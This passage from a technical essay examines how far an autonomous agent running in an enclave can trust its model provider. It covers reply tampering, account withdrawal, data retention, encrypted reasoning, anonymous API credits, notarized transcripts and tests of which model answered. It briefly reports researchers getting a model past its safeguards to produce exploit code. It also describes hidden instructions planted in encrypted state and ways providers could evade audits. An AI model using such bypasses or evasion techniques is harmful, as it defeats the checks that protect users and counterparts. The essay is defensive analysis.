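Suppose the model proposes to pay 2 coins to B, and the provider changes this to 5 coins to A. The wrapper's rules allow both the new amount and the new recipient, so the wrapper pays A and cannot detect the change.

Anthropic openly influences actions in a milder way. When a customer uses its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots, Anthropic runs extra classifiers that look for malicious instructions in the images. If they find any, they steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before it acts. This is sensible when a person is watching, but if the agent runs unattended, nobody will answer. The agent's wrapper also can't determine whether Claude asked on its own or because the provider steered it. Anthropic lets customers opt out.

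Many wrappers read a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and a classifier can stop the model halfway. With automatic fallback, a second model continues from the first one's text but does not receive its tool calls, and Anthropic tells developers to drop those calls from the history. A wrapper that carries out each call as soon as it arrives might pay B 2 coins when the first model proposes the payment and 2 more when the second model does. The wrapper can avoid this by waiting for the complete reply and ignoring any tool call that comes before the last handoff.

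For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed tool call against an approved scope before running it, and to refuse the call when no review is available. Like the spending cap, this check cannot catch the changed payment to A, because that payment breaks no rule.

### Withdrawal of a model or an account

A wrapper always detects a complete cut-off, but it may not receive the reason. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes OpenAI's rule for that model, which says OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious cyber traffic passes a threshold. API requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`, which indicates the reason.

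Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order, not because of any particular customer's behavior. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

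Although the directive did not cover Americans, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that called the model about once a minute. A call succeeded shortly before 9:58 pm Eastern time. The next call, at 9:59, came four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived and returned a "not found" error with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

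The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It had argued in its first statement that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. It also says that the letter did not explain the security concern. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which is an interested party.

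The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding. An agent that resumed work on 1 July used the same model name as before but was subject to a stricter filter.

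Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. An agent that pays from its own wallet and has no reachable operator would find it hard to pass a nationality check.

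### A router adds a second company

A router can do everything described so far, because it also handles the plain text. It can add its own instructions and filters, and it chooses M by deciding which provider gets the request. It can also cut the agent off even when every provider is willing to serve the agent.

The provider's notices also pass through the router. A router that translates several companies' formats into one may drop details such as the category of a refusal or which model actually answered, even if its operator is honest. A wrapper that relies on those fields should check that the router preserves them.

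If p is again the chance that the provider abuses its position in a given week, and the router independently does so with probability q, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

For small values this is close to p + q. If p and q are each one in a thousand, it is about two in a thousand. In return, the router protects the agent against a single provider's refusal or outage, since it can send the request to another provider.

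### Failover keeps the agent running under another model

Failover means switching automatically to a second service when the first one fails. If two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

The failures on 12 June were linked because the directive applied to the model, so buying Fable 5 through another cloud company did not help. After restoring the model on its own platform, Anthropic still had to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. An agent could have kept running only by using a different model, such as Opus 4.8, which the error message recommended.

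The agent may make different decisions with the replacement model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, the scores are 29.3% and 13.4%. A counterpart who trusted the agent because of its behavior under Fable 5 would have no such evidence for Opus 4.8, even though the wrapper's measurement would be identical.

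Some of the first model's reasoning is also lost when a new model takes over. Claude models can return blocks of reasoning that the wrapper sends back with the next call. Anthropic says that other models normally can't read Fable 5's blocks, so the API drops them. The new model still gets the transcript, which includes what the agent promised yesterday but may not include the reason for the promise.

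Failover also lets the host influence which provider the agent uses. The host can see where each connection goes and block it, so if the wrapper tries one provider and then another, the host can force it to use the second by blocking the first. An operator who also runs the host could use this to pick whichever model on the list is easiest to persuade, regaining some of the influence that the enclave was supposed to remove. With a router, the host sees only the router's address and can't block individual providers, but the router can choose the provider itself.

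A wrapper can limit the damage by giving the replacement model fewer powers. It could let that model answer messages while freezing all payments except the server bill, which a fixed rule can pay without a model. A hostile host could still force a freeze by blocking the first provider, but it could already stop every payment by switching off the machine.

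## What can the provider see and keep, and can the operator see it too?

A provider can harm an agent without changing any of its replies, simply by reading its requests. A single call can give away:

- the agent's standing instructions, including any limits its makers wrote into the prompt;
- whatever the wrapper has retrieved from memory for this step;
- plans that the model set out in earlier replies;
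- tool results, such as balances, private messages and price quotes;
- the time and length of the call;
- the account that pays for it.

The wrapper resends the history h with every call, so most of this reaches the provider again. If a private message enters the history on 1 March and the wrapper drops it on 1 June, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will still hold a copy until 1 July.

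### What a leaked price costs

Suppose the agent with 100 coins rents its server from B by the week. It would pay up to 5 coins, and B would accept as little as 2. If neither knows the other's limit and they settle halfway, the price is 3.5 coins and each side gains 1.5. If B learns the agent's limit, B can hold out for 4.9 coins. The agent then gains 0.1 coins a week instead of 1.5, so the leak costs it about 73 coins a year.

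The wrapper's spending rules don't help, because B is on the list of recipients and 4.9 coins is within the daily cap. The model's replies are genuine and the attestation is valid. The agent can observe only a seller who won't lower the price. A provider that rewrites replies risks leaving evidence in the agent's transcript, but one that leaks a price leaves no evidence there, so fear of exposure is a weaker deterrent.

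B might learn the limit from an employee of the provider or from someone who broke into its logs. B might also be the provider itself. Conway, for example, sells Automatons both servers and model calls, so it could read what an agent would pay for a server before quoting a price, though fixed public prices would remove the temptation. An agent that trades in a thin market has a similar problem, since anyone who reads its plan to buy can buy before it does.

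A wrapper can keep the limit out of the prompt. The model then writes the messages, and the wrapper rejects any deal above 5 coins. The provider still learns which offers the wrapper rejected, but so does B. The drawback is that the model has to bargain without access to the limit.

### How long the text stays

| Terms | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety |
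| OpenAI, default for its Responses API | Response data, so that later calls can refer to it | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or replies in the logs, apart from flagged images | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Prompts and replies | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic, zero data retention on other models | Nothing once the reply has gone out, unless flagged or legally required | Not applicable |
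| Anthropic, flagged sessions under any terms | Prompts and replies | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that zero retention is available for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if Anthropic expressly authorizes it. If an organization with retention switched off calls Fable 5, the API returns an error. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests, so the company's safety systems need stored data. The rule Anthropic published on 9 June 2026 had no exception for zero-retention customers. Under the current version, Anthropic temporarily offers some of them zero retention for internal business applications and may withdraw the offer.

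Anthropic's pages are harder to reconcile for its other models. The API page says Anthropic doesn't keep conversations by default, but *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls 30-day retention "standard" and mentions organizations that already have it. An agent without a special agreement should assume its conversations are kept for 30 days.

OpenAI customers need prior approval for zero retention, and OpenAI can rule it out for particular models after giving a customer written notice. It may then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs that staff don't read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI is investigating or trying to prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged text and let staff review it.

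Buying the model through a cloud company changes who holds the data. Amazon Bedrock customers choose a retention mode. In *Data retention*, AWS promises that in the "none" mode it doesn't write requests or responses to durable storage or share them with the model's maker.

Under zero retention, the provider promises not to store data, but its classifiers still screen each prompt, and the wrapper cannot check that anything was deleted.

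### What courts and governments can compel

Under their retention terms, OpenAI may keep logs beyond 30 days where the law requires it, and Anthropic may keep logs for the same reason even for customers with zero retention. OpenAI must also report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps flagged images for manual review whatever the customer's retention arrangement.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of sensitive chats in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that."

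A court that cannot get data out of the enclave can order the provider to hand over the agent's prompts, which contain much of the same material, even if the agent's makers say that nobody can open its memory. If the provider keeps prompts only briefly, it will have fewer old ones to hand over, but it might still have to start saving new ones.

### Memory that the enclave can't read

Many models write private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw text of this reasoning, and their APIs return encrypted state instead, according to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla.ai, which is building a competing tool. The wrapper can store this state and send it back with the next call, but only the provider can decrypt it.

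OpenAI can also encrypt part of the history through a feature called compaction. When the history passes a length that the developer sets (200,000 tokens in the sample code), the server condenses it into an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A separate compaction service keeps the user's messages readable. It replaces the model's earlier messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item, according to documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar item, which developers must send back unmodified.

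For an agent that uses these features, the history has two parts:

h = (t, e)

where t is readable text and e is the encrypted state. The wrapper can edit t freely but can only keep or discard e. It can save its own copy of everything it sent and received, so it need not lose any facts. But it can't find out what the model concluded, or which details survived compaction. If a counterpart later asks why the agent paid A, the answer may exist only in e.

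A hostile provider could plant an instruction in e that would stay there for weeks, and an auditor who read every readable word of the transcript would miss it.

Refusing the encrypted state can make an agent much less capable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test program, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

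OpenAI was testing its own model and reported the combined effect of the two settings. The comparison probably also overstates the loss for a well-designed wrapper, which could have the model write readable notes to itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested a setup closer to that with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when it could carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% when the test program kept its opaque reasoning and used compaction. The run with notes cost $26,000, and the other cost $19,000.

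Notes recover some of the loss but leave a gap of 37 points, at least on long puzzle games. An agent that posts a recipe every half hour would probably lose little by starting each post from scratch, but one that negotiates with the same people for weeks has more reason to accept memory it can't read.

### The account owner's way back in

An enclave keeps the operator away from the agent's memory, but the operator may be able to get the same text from the provider. TEE_HEE's configuration file held API keys, so somebody had opened the accounts behind those keys before the enclave started. Whoever owns such an account can do a good deal from outside:

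| What the account owner can do | Result | What the wrapper notices |
|---|---|---|
| Have Anthropic's monitoring data stored in the owner's own cloud | The owner can read the agent's conversations | Nothing in the replies |
| Turn on 30-day retention at Anthropic | Anthropic keeps new requests, and the old API key still works | Calls to Fable models start to succeed; otherwise probably nothing |
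| Turn that retention off again | The agent loses access to Fable models, unless Anthropic has authorized zero retention | An error |
| Switch on Anthropic's settings for US health data | The API blocks features such as code execution, and no administrator can undo it | An error when it uses a blocked feature |
| Disable zero retention for a project at OpenAI | Prompts go into the abuse logs again | Probably nothing |
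| Stop paying, or revoke the key | The agent loses its model | An error |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announces a system for companies that don't want Anthropic to hold their data. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software looks for misuse and sends any alerts to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

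OpenAI describes a similar design in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer keeps the content and gets full alerts, while OpenAI's staff see only each alert's category and severity.

Both companies designed these systems to protect a customer from its provider, and they treat the customer as entitled to read everything. If the customer is the operator of an enclave-hosted agent, the enclave was supposed to lock that customer out. Someone who trusts the agent's attestation and tells it a secret may therefore be telling the operator too.

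None of these settings lets an operator write the agent's replies, but an operator that can read the prompts knows what the agent is planning, and one that controls the account can stop the agent. An operator can therefore read the agent's prompts and still truthfully say that it has no access to the enclave.

### An account that belongs to the agent

Keeping the API key in the enclave doesn't solve this, because an account owner can usually log in and create another key. The enclave has to hold the account itself, including the password, the email address and every recovery method. The TEE_HEE project did this for its X account, and a similar procedure could work for an account with a model provider, if the provider's support staff don't give it back to the person who opened it.

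If the operator's bank card still pays the bill, the operator can stop the agent by canceling the card. The operator loses that power if the agent pays from a wallet whose key only the enclave holds. But, as with the Automaton, the wallet can help the provider identify the agent. One developer describes a system like this in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum. The agent pays once and then signs in with its wallet, so the server recognizes the wallet in every request. The developer accepts this because customers want continuity between sessions.

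If an agent owns its account so that the operator is locked out, the provider may also keep more of the agent's text. Anthropic and OpenAI both direct customers who want zero retention to their sales teams, and an agent with no human representative may have trouble getting approval. Without approval, it would have the default terms, under which the provider may keep its text for 30 days.

### Credits that nobody can trace to a deposit

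Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose a way to pay for API calls without an account. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, the same technique that let Phala hide TEE_HEE's settings. Applied to an agent, it would work like this:

1. The wrapper creates a secret number k inside the enclave. It deposits an amount D in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and registers Hash(k) there.
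2. Each call uses a numbered ticket, i, starting from zero. The wrapper proves that its secret belongs to one of the registered deposits, without revealing which, and that it can afford the call.
3. The wrapper also sends a code derived from k and i, which marks the ticket as spent but does not identify the depositor.
4. The provider answers and refunds whatever the call did not use.

The agent can afford a call when

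(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

where C_max is the most that one call can cost and R is the total refunded so far. Refunds make a large difference. One participant in the discussion said that calls to GPT-5.2 through OpenRouter needed a budget of more than $5 but cost about a cent on average. At exactly those prices, a $100 deposit would pay for 20 calls without refunds and 9,501 with them.

A cheat who spends one ticket on two different messages gives away the secret, k. Each call reveals a point (x, y) on the line y = k + a·x, where x is a hash of the message and a depends on k and i. You can't learn anything useful about k from one point, but two points fix the line. If k is 7 and a is 3, the points might be (2, 13) and (5, 22). Anyone can then work out the slope, (22 − 13)/(5 − 2) = 3, calculate k = 13 − 3·2 = 7, and claim the deposit.

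If the secret k never leaves the enclave, the operator has no account to log in to and no card to cancel. The provider can still refuse a request, and it can destroy a second deposit if it decides that a message broke its rules, though it can't keep the money. The scheme is still mostly a proposal. One team in the discussion built a demonstration, but left out the rate limits and the penalty for cheating.

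### What the prompts still reveal

These credits hide which deposit paid for a call and whether two calls came from the same depositor. The deposit itself is still a public transaction, so if the first anonymous call arrives a minute after a new deposit, the provider can guess that the new depositor made it.

The engineer omarespejel, replying in *ZK API Usage Credits*, pointed out that response lengths and delays can also link requests. One flaw in vLLM, a common program for serving models, made it possible to tell almost perfectly from timing differences whether two requests began with the same eight tokens. The developers fixed it, but servers that reuse earlier computation remain prone to similar leaks.

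An agent is even easier to follow than a person, because each call repeats most of the previous one. If the wrapper sends back encrypted reasoning, the provider can recognize an item it issued. An agent that wants untraceable calls may therefore have to give up the memory that helped GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent publishes its replies, the provider can also search for a sentence its model generated and find the agent's account.

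Pham and colleagues tested how well a curious provider could identify people from anonymous prompts alone. They used more than 175,000 conversations from two public collections, SWE-Chat (programmers using coding agents) and WildChat (general chat). They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and matched anonymous conversations to the most similar identified ones. With the matching threshold set so that at most 10% of unknown users were mistaken for known ones, the method identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the programmers and up to about 10% of the general users.

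The higher figure is uncertain because there were only about 30 identifiable programmers, and an attacker who identifies one conversation has not identified them all. But a real provider would also see the file paths, web addresses and usernames that Pham and colleagues removed. Rewriting the prompts to disguise the author's style made almost no difference.

A participant in the forum discussion argued that the credits would still be worth having. Even if a provider links 80% of someone's requests through content and timing, the other 20% may concern a different subject and stay anonymous. That helps a person who asks about restaurants in one conversation and politics in another, but is less help to an agent whose prompts all carry the same instructions and history.

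Some services also hide the customer's network address. OpenGradient uses a relay that receives the address but can't read the prompt, and an enclave that reads the prompt but doesn't receive the address. The enclave then forwards the prompt to the model provider. Unless hardware on the provider's side hides the text, the provider can still read that B has asked for 4.2 coins and that the agent would pay 5.

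## What does a signed record of an API call prove?

Suppose the agent with 100 coins pays 5 to A and leaves B's bill unpaid. The operator claims that the provider's reply named A, and the provider denies it. The agent's log can't settle the dispute if the operator could have edited the log. A signed transcript might settle it, because it is a cryptographic record that a given server sent a given reply to a given request.

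HTTPS doesn't produce a signed record of an API call. Once a TLS connection is open, both ends use the same secret keys, so a client that can check the server's messages can also forge them. The client can verify that a reply is real, but its own record doesn't prove that to anyone else. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a transcript that a client has recorded alone to a screenshot of a bank balance.

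*AEX* proposes that the provider sign its own replies. If the provider doesn't sign them, a witness has to take part while the connection is open, because no later proof can show that the session happened. The witness can be an enclave that makes the call or a notary that shares the connection's keys.

### An enclave that relays the call

Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Town Crier*, introduced a system that uses an enclave to feed web data to smart contracts. In an example on Hacking Distributed (2017), a computer science blog, a flight insurance contract needs data from a flight-tracking site, and no customer can prove what the site said. Brousseau, in *TLS sessions from within TEEs*, describes a newer relay at Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys, and lists language-model APIs among its possible uses. For a model call, such a relay would work like this:

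1. The client encrypts its request to a key that the relay's attestation covers.
2. The relay opens a TLS connection to the API. It creates the session keys inside the enclave and checks the server's certificate there.
3. The relay's host carries the encrypted packets. If it sends them to the wrong server, the certificate check fails.
4. The relay signs the request, the reply, the server's name and the time.
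5. A counterpart checks the signature and the relay's attestation.

The relay should forward the body of each request and response unchanged, as Xie and colleagues built theirs to do. If a relay rewrites tool calls or translates between formats, its signature proves only that the relay's code ran, not that the client's exact request reached the provider.

The relay reads everything, including the API key, so a client that uses a relay has to trust its enclave to keep this data secret as well as to run the right code.

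### A notary that can't read the text

TLSNotary, which a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation develops, avoids showing the text to the witness. It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. TLSNotary's *Introduction* sets out the procedure:

1. The client and the notary set up the TLS connection together. Each holds only a share of the session keys, so the client can't forge a reply alone.
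2. The client exchanges messages with the server, using the notary's help to encrypt and decrypt them. The server sees an ordinary connection, and the notary sees no readable text.
3. The notary signs commitments to the text and the server's identity. A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it.
4. The client shows a counterpart whichever parts of the transcript it chooses and proves that they match the commitments.
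5. The counterpart checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

The notary still learns the time of the session, the length of each message and the number of round trips, according to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A dishonest notary could also help a client invent a session. A counterpart can guard against this by demanding signatures from several independent notaries.

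Splitting the keys takes a lot of bandwidth. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1 KB request with a 2 KB reply took 3.6 seconds on a simulated fiber connection and 14.5 seconds on cable, mostly because the client first had to upload about 30 MB. The same exchange took 1.0 and 1.6 seconds in a faster mode, where the notary forwards the encrypted traffic itself. But in this mode the client holds the full session keys, so a dishonest client that also controlled the network between the notary and the server could forge a reply.

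The software supports only TLS 1.2, and PSE's *TLSNotary*, the lab's roadmap, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. A provider that dropped TLS 1.2 would unintentionally end notarized calls to its API.

### A proof for each part of the agent

In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues at the University of Oxford combined relays and notaries in a framework called Verifiable Execution Traces (VET). Each agent has an Agent Identity Document that identifies its core model and every tool, and describes how to check the output of each. The entry for a language model might include the model's name, the API address, the version of TLSNotary and the notary's public key. The agent's ID is a hash of this document, so changing the model or notary changes the ID.

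The document also contains hashes of the code that turns the agent's history into an API request and the reply into text and tool calls. Without these, a host could slip "buy my token" into the request and obtain a perfectly genuine reply. A verifier makes three checks:

1. The notary's signature is valid and the exchange took place with the right domain.
2. The request and reply fit the code that the document specifies.
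3. The agent's claimed output matches what that code extracts from the reply.

A theorem connects these checks to the whole agent. Suppose that each part's proof always passes after an honest run, and that a certain class of attackers can't forge it. Then the combined proof also passes after an honest run, and nobody who belongs to all of those classes can forge it. In symbols,

Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

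where each Adv is the class of attackers that a proof withstands. If a notary vouches for the core and an enclave relay vouches for the price feed, the agent's proof is safe from someone who has neither corrupted the notary nor broken the relay.

A verifier checks each part's proof and also checks that the parts fit together, so a false output can pass only if at least one proof is forged. If an attacker can forge any one proof with probability at most ε, the chance that at least one of n proofs is forged is at most nε, which is tiny if ε is small enough.

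The theorem covers only the outputs that a verifier sees. A host can still suppress an output, delay it or present an old one as new. It can also ask the model the same question ten times and publish the answer it prefers, with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim to authenticate outputs and describe independence from the host as a goal they have not reached.

### What the proofs cost in time

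Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five models, with 500-byte requests and 1 KB replies. The last column gives the time for the 32nd message of a conversation and compares it with a direct call.

| Model | Direct call | Through an enclave relay | First notarized call | 32nd notarized call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
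| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

The reported overhead was about 1–20% for a relay and 15–80% for a first notarized call. By the 32nd round, a notarized call took roughly two to seven times as long as a direct one, or nearly eight times as long for the fastest model. The delay grows because each call resends the whole conversation, and the notary's work increases with the amount of text, not the size of the model. The relative slowdown is smaller for a slow model because its own thinking time is longer.

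The paper's abstract gives the overhead as "typically under 3×", but four of the five models exceeded that by round 32. Both can be true if the abstract refers to an average. For example, a notarized 32-round session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136.1 seconds, about 2.4 times the 57.6 seconds that 32 direct calls would take at 1.80 seconds each. For a long conversation with a fast model, "under 3×" is too optimistic.

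The test conversations were also small, ending with less than 50 KB of text. The largest notary sessions in the study could carry 64 KB each way. An agent with a 100,000-token history sends about 400 KB with every call, at about four characters per token. TLSNotary's FAQ projected an upload of about 10 MB for each kilobyte sent. At that rate, each call would require a 4 GB upload, which would take 32 seconds on a gigabit line. Grigor and colleagues suggest having the agent summarize older messages, which would keep the calls short but discard detail.

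### VeriTrade

To try VET on a real task, Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade. It collects cryptocurrency prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a prediction market. It then prompts Claude Haiku 4.5 for a trading decision and trades on CoW Swap, a decentralized exchange. Each decision comes with a proof that anyone can inspect.

VeriTrade fetches prices through an enclave relay because they are public. For calls to the language model, Grigor and colleagues tested a relay and a notary 20 times each. A decision took 4.20 seconds on average with the relay and 5.80 seconds with the notary. They chose the notary because the call carries an API key and may carry a secret trading prompt, and because an agent that trades only periodically can tolerate the extra 1.6 seconds.

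### The server answered, but which model?

VeriTrade's identity document names the model `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`. VeriTrade's proof shows that Anthropic's server returned a particular reply to a particular request. If the reply contains the model's name, Anthropic's server supplied that name.

In the earlier formula r = F(M(s + h)), a signed transcript proves what the history h and the reply r were, but gives no evidence about the added instructions s, the model M or the filter F. Anthropic could run a different model or add a paragraph to the system prompt, and the transcript would still pass every check. The Ethereum group IPTF makes the general point that if a server supplies false data, the notarized transcript is "technically valid but semantically wrong".

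Grigor and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that each API behaves as specified and doesn't collude with the host. The method works if only the host is dishonest, because a host can't fake a notarized reply from a company it doesn't control.

The proof relies heavily on this assumption if the operator has a friend at the provider or owns the server named in the identity document. A counterpart should therefore find out who runs each domain on the list. In the benchmarks, the researchers reached OpenAI's GPT-4o through an endpoint belonging to another company, RedPill. A transcript of those calls proves that RedPill answered. It doesn't prove that RedPill passed on OpenAI's reply, or show which model ran. Identifying the model would require testing it from the outside or repeating the computation.

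### An enclave-hosted agent can sign for itself

An agent in an enclave can show that its operator didn't write the reply without using an outside relay or a notary. Its wrapper can create the TLS keys inside the enclave and check the server's certificate there, just as a relay does. The wrapper then only has to hash the request and reply, add the server's name and the time, and sign the result with the key that its attestation covers. Because the wrapper holds the session keys, it could in principle forge a reply, but a counterpart can check in the published code that it doesn't. Producing the signed record takes a fraction of a second and works with any version of TLS.

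| What somebody tries | Log kept by the operator | Transcript signed in the agent's enclave | Transcript signed by a notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator rewrites a reply afterward | Succeeds | Fails unless the operator breaks the enclave | Fails unless the notary helps |
| The operator asks ten times and shows the best answer | Succeeds | Fails if the code asks once and the host can't rewind the agent | Succeeds |
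| The provider runs a cheaper model | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The provider adds hidden instructions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

For TEE_HEE or any similar agent, then, a notary mostly solves a problem that the enclave has already solved. The provider can still trigger any action that the wrapper would take in response to some reply, by sending that reply.

A notary's other advantage is secrecy, which also matters less here. Peer, a protocol for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, recently moved its payment checks into an enclave on Amazon's cloud, cutting the time from about 30 seconds to under one. TLSNotary, which admits that it isn't neutral, accepts in *Where does your trust live?* (2026) that this made Peer's signatures harder to forge, but objects that users' login credentials now enter somebody else's hardware. The objection is fair for people whose credentials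 would otherwise go only to their bank. But an enclave-hosted agent already keeps its prompts and API key in the enclave, so signing transcripts there doesn't expose either to anyone new.

Notarization still helps if the enclave is broken. An attacker who extracts the agent's signing key can sign any reply, but can't make an honest notary sign one that the server never sent. A cautious agent could notarize only its largest payments and sign everything else itself.

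### Evidence for a later dispute

In the argument over the 5 coins, a signed transcript shows that the API's server sent a reply naming A. This means the operator didn't invent the reply, and the provider can't plausibly deny sending it. The transcript doesn't show whether the model chose A or somebody at the provider changed the name. But if a court orders the provider to produce its logs, and they record that the model chose B, the mismatch exposes the change. If the provider deleted its logs after 30 days, the agent may hold the only reliable copy of the exchange.

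A signed record also proves what a provider claimed about itself. If a former employee later reveals that a company was running a smaller model than the one named in its replies, every customer with signed transcripts can prove which model the company claimed to be running and when.

Refusals are useful evidence too, though there is nothing to sign if the provider doesn't answer at all. TLSNotary's list of uses includes proving "You were blocked from using an app". An agent that missed a payment because a classifier stopped its request could show B the refusal, and B might then wait a day before switching off the server.

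The date of a call matters in most disputes, but Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't establish it well enough to stop someone from reusing an old proof. They suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or a publicly generated random number that nobody could have known in advance.

A router makes it harder to assign blame, because the transcript names the router's server and not the provider's. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proposes running the router's own code in an enclave, which would let a customer check which provider and model the router called. An honest router operator could then show that it was not to blame. The provider could still claim that someone had compromised the router's enclave or the agent's. It would be much harder for the provider to disown a reply it had signed, so *AEX*'s approach would give the agent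 better evidence, if providers could be persuaded to sign replies that might be used against them.

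## Can outside tests or recomputation show which model answered?

A signed transcript ties a reply to a server, but identifying the model that wrote the reply takes other evidence. A tester can send the API many requests and look for signs of a different model in the answers. If the weights are available, someone can also rerun the same request and compare the results.

### Comparing two samples of text

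Suppose a model asked for a random digit answers 7 about 30% of the time, while a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. A single 7 is almost no evidence either way. Over 100 requests, the real model should produce about 30 sevens, give or take five, so 50 would be strong evidence of a swap.

A two-sample test applies the same idea to ordinary text. The tester collects some replies from the API and others from a trusted reference copy of the model, then calculates whether both sets could plausibly have the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. Let a be the average count for two replies from the API, b for two replies from the reference copy, and c for one of each. The test statistic is

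a + b − 2c

This value is close to zero if the two sources' replies are similar and grows as they become more different. The tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates the value to see how large it could be by chance alone.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% for changes such as compression and watermarking. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested commercial APIs for four Llama models. Of the 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

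A deviation doesn't prove fraud, since a bug in the serving software can also cause one. However, some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. The test needs many replies because almost any single reply could have come from either model. It also needs a trusted reference, because if the reference replies came from the same substitute, the two sets would match.

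### Ways to beat a text test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could evade outside tests. The provider could serve a compressed copy of the model, or randomly mix genuine and substitute replies. It could also recognize benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, which defeats any test that relies on a fixed list of prompts.

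| Test | What Cai and colleagues tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained to recognize each model's style | Copies compressed to 8 bits | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | A system prompt giving it a false name | Usually fooled the test |
| Two-sample test | Compressed copies of small models | Power below 20% |
| Two-sample test | A compressed copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, used for 20% of replies | Power of about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate |
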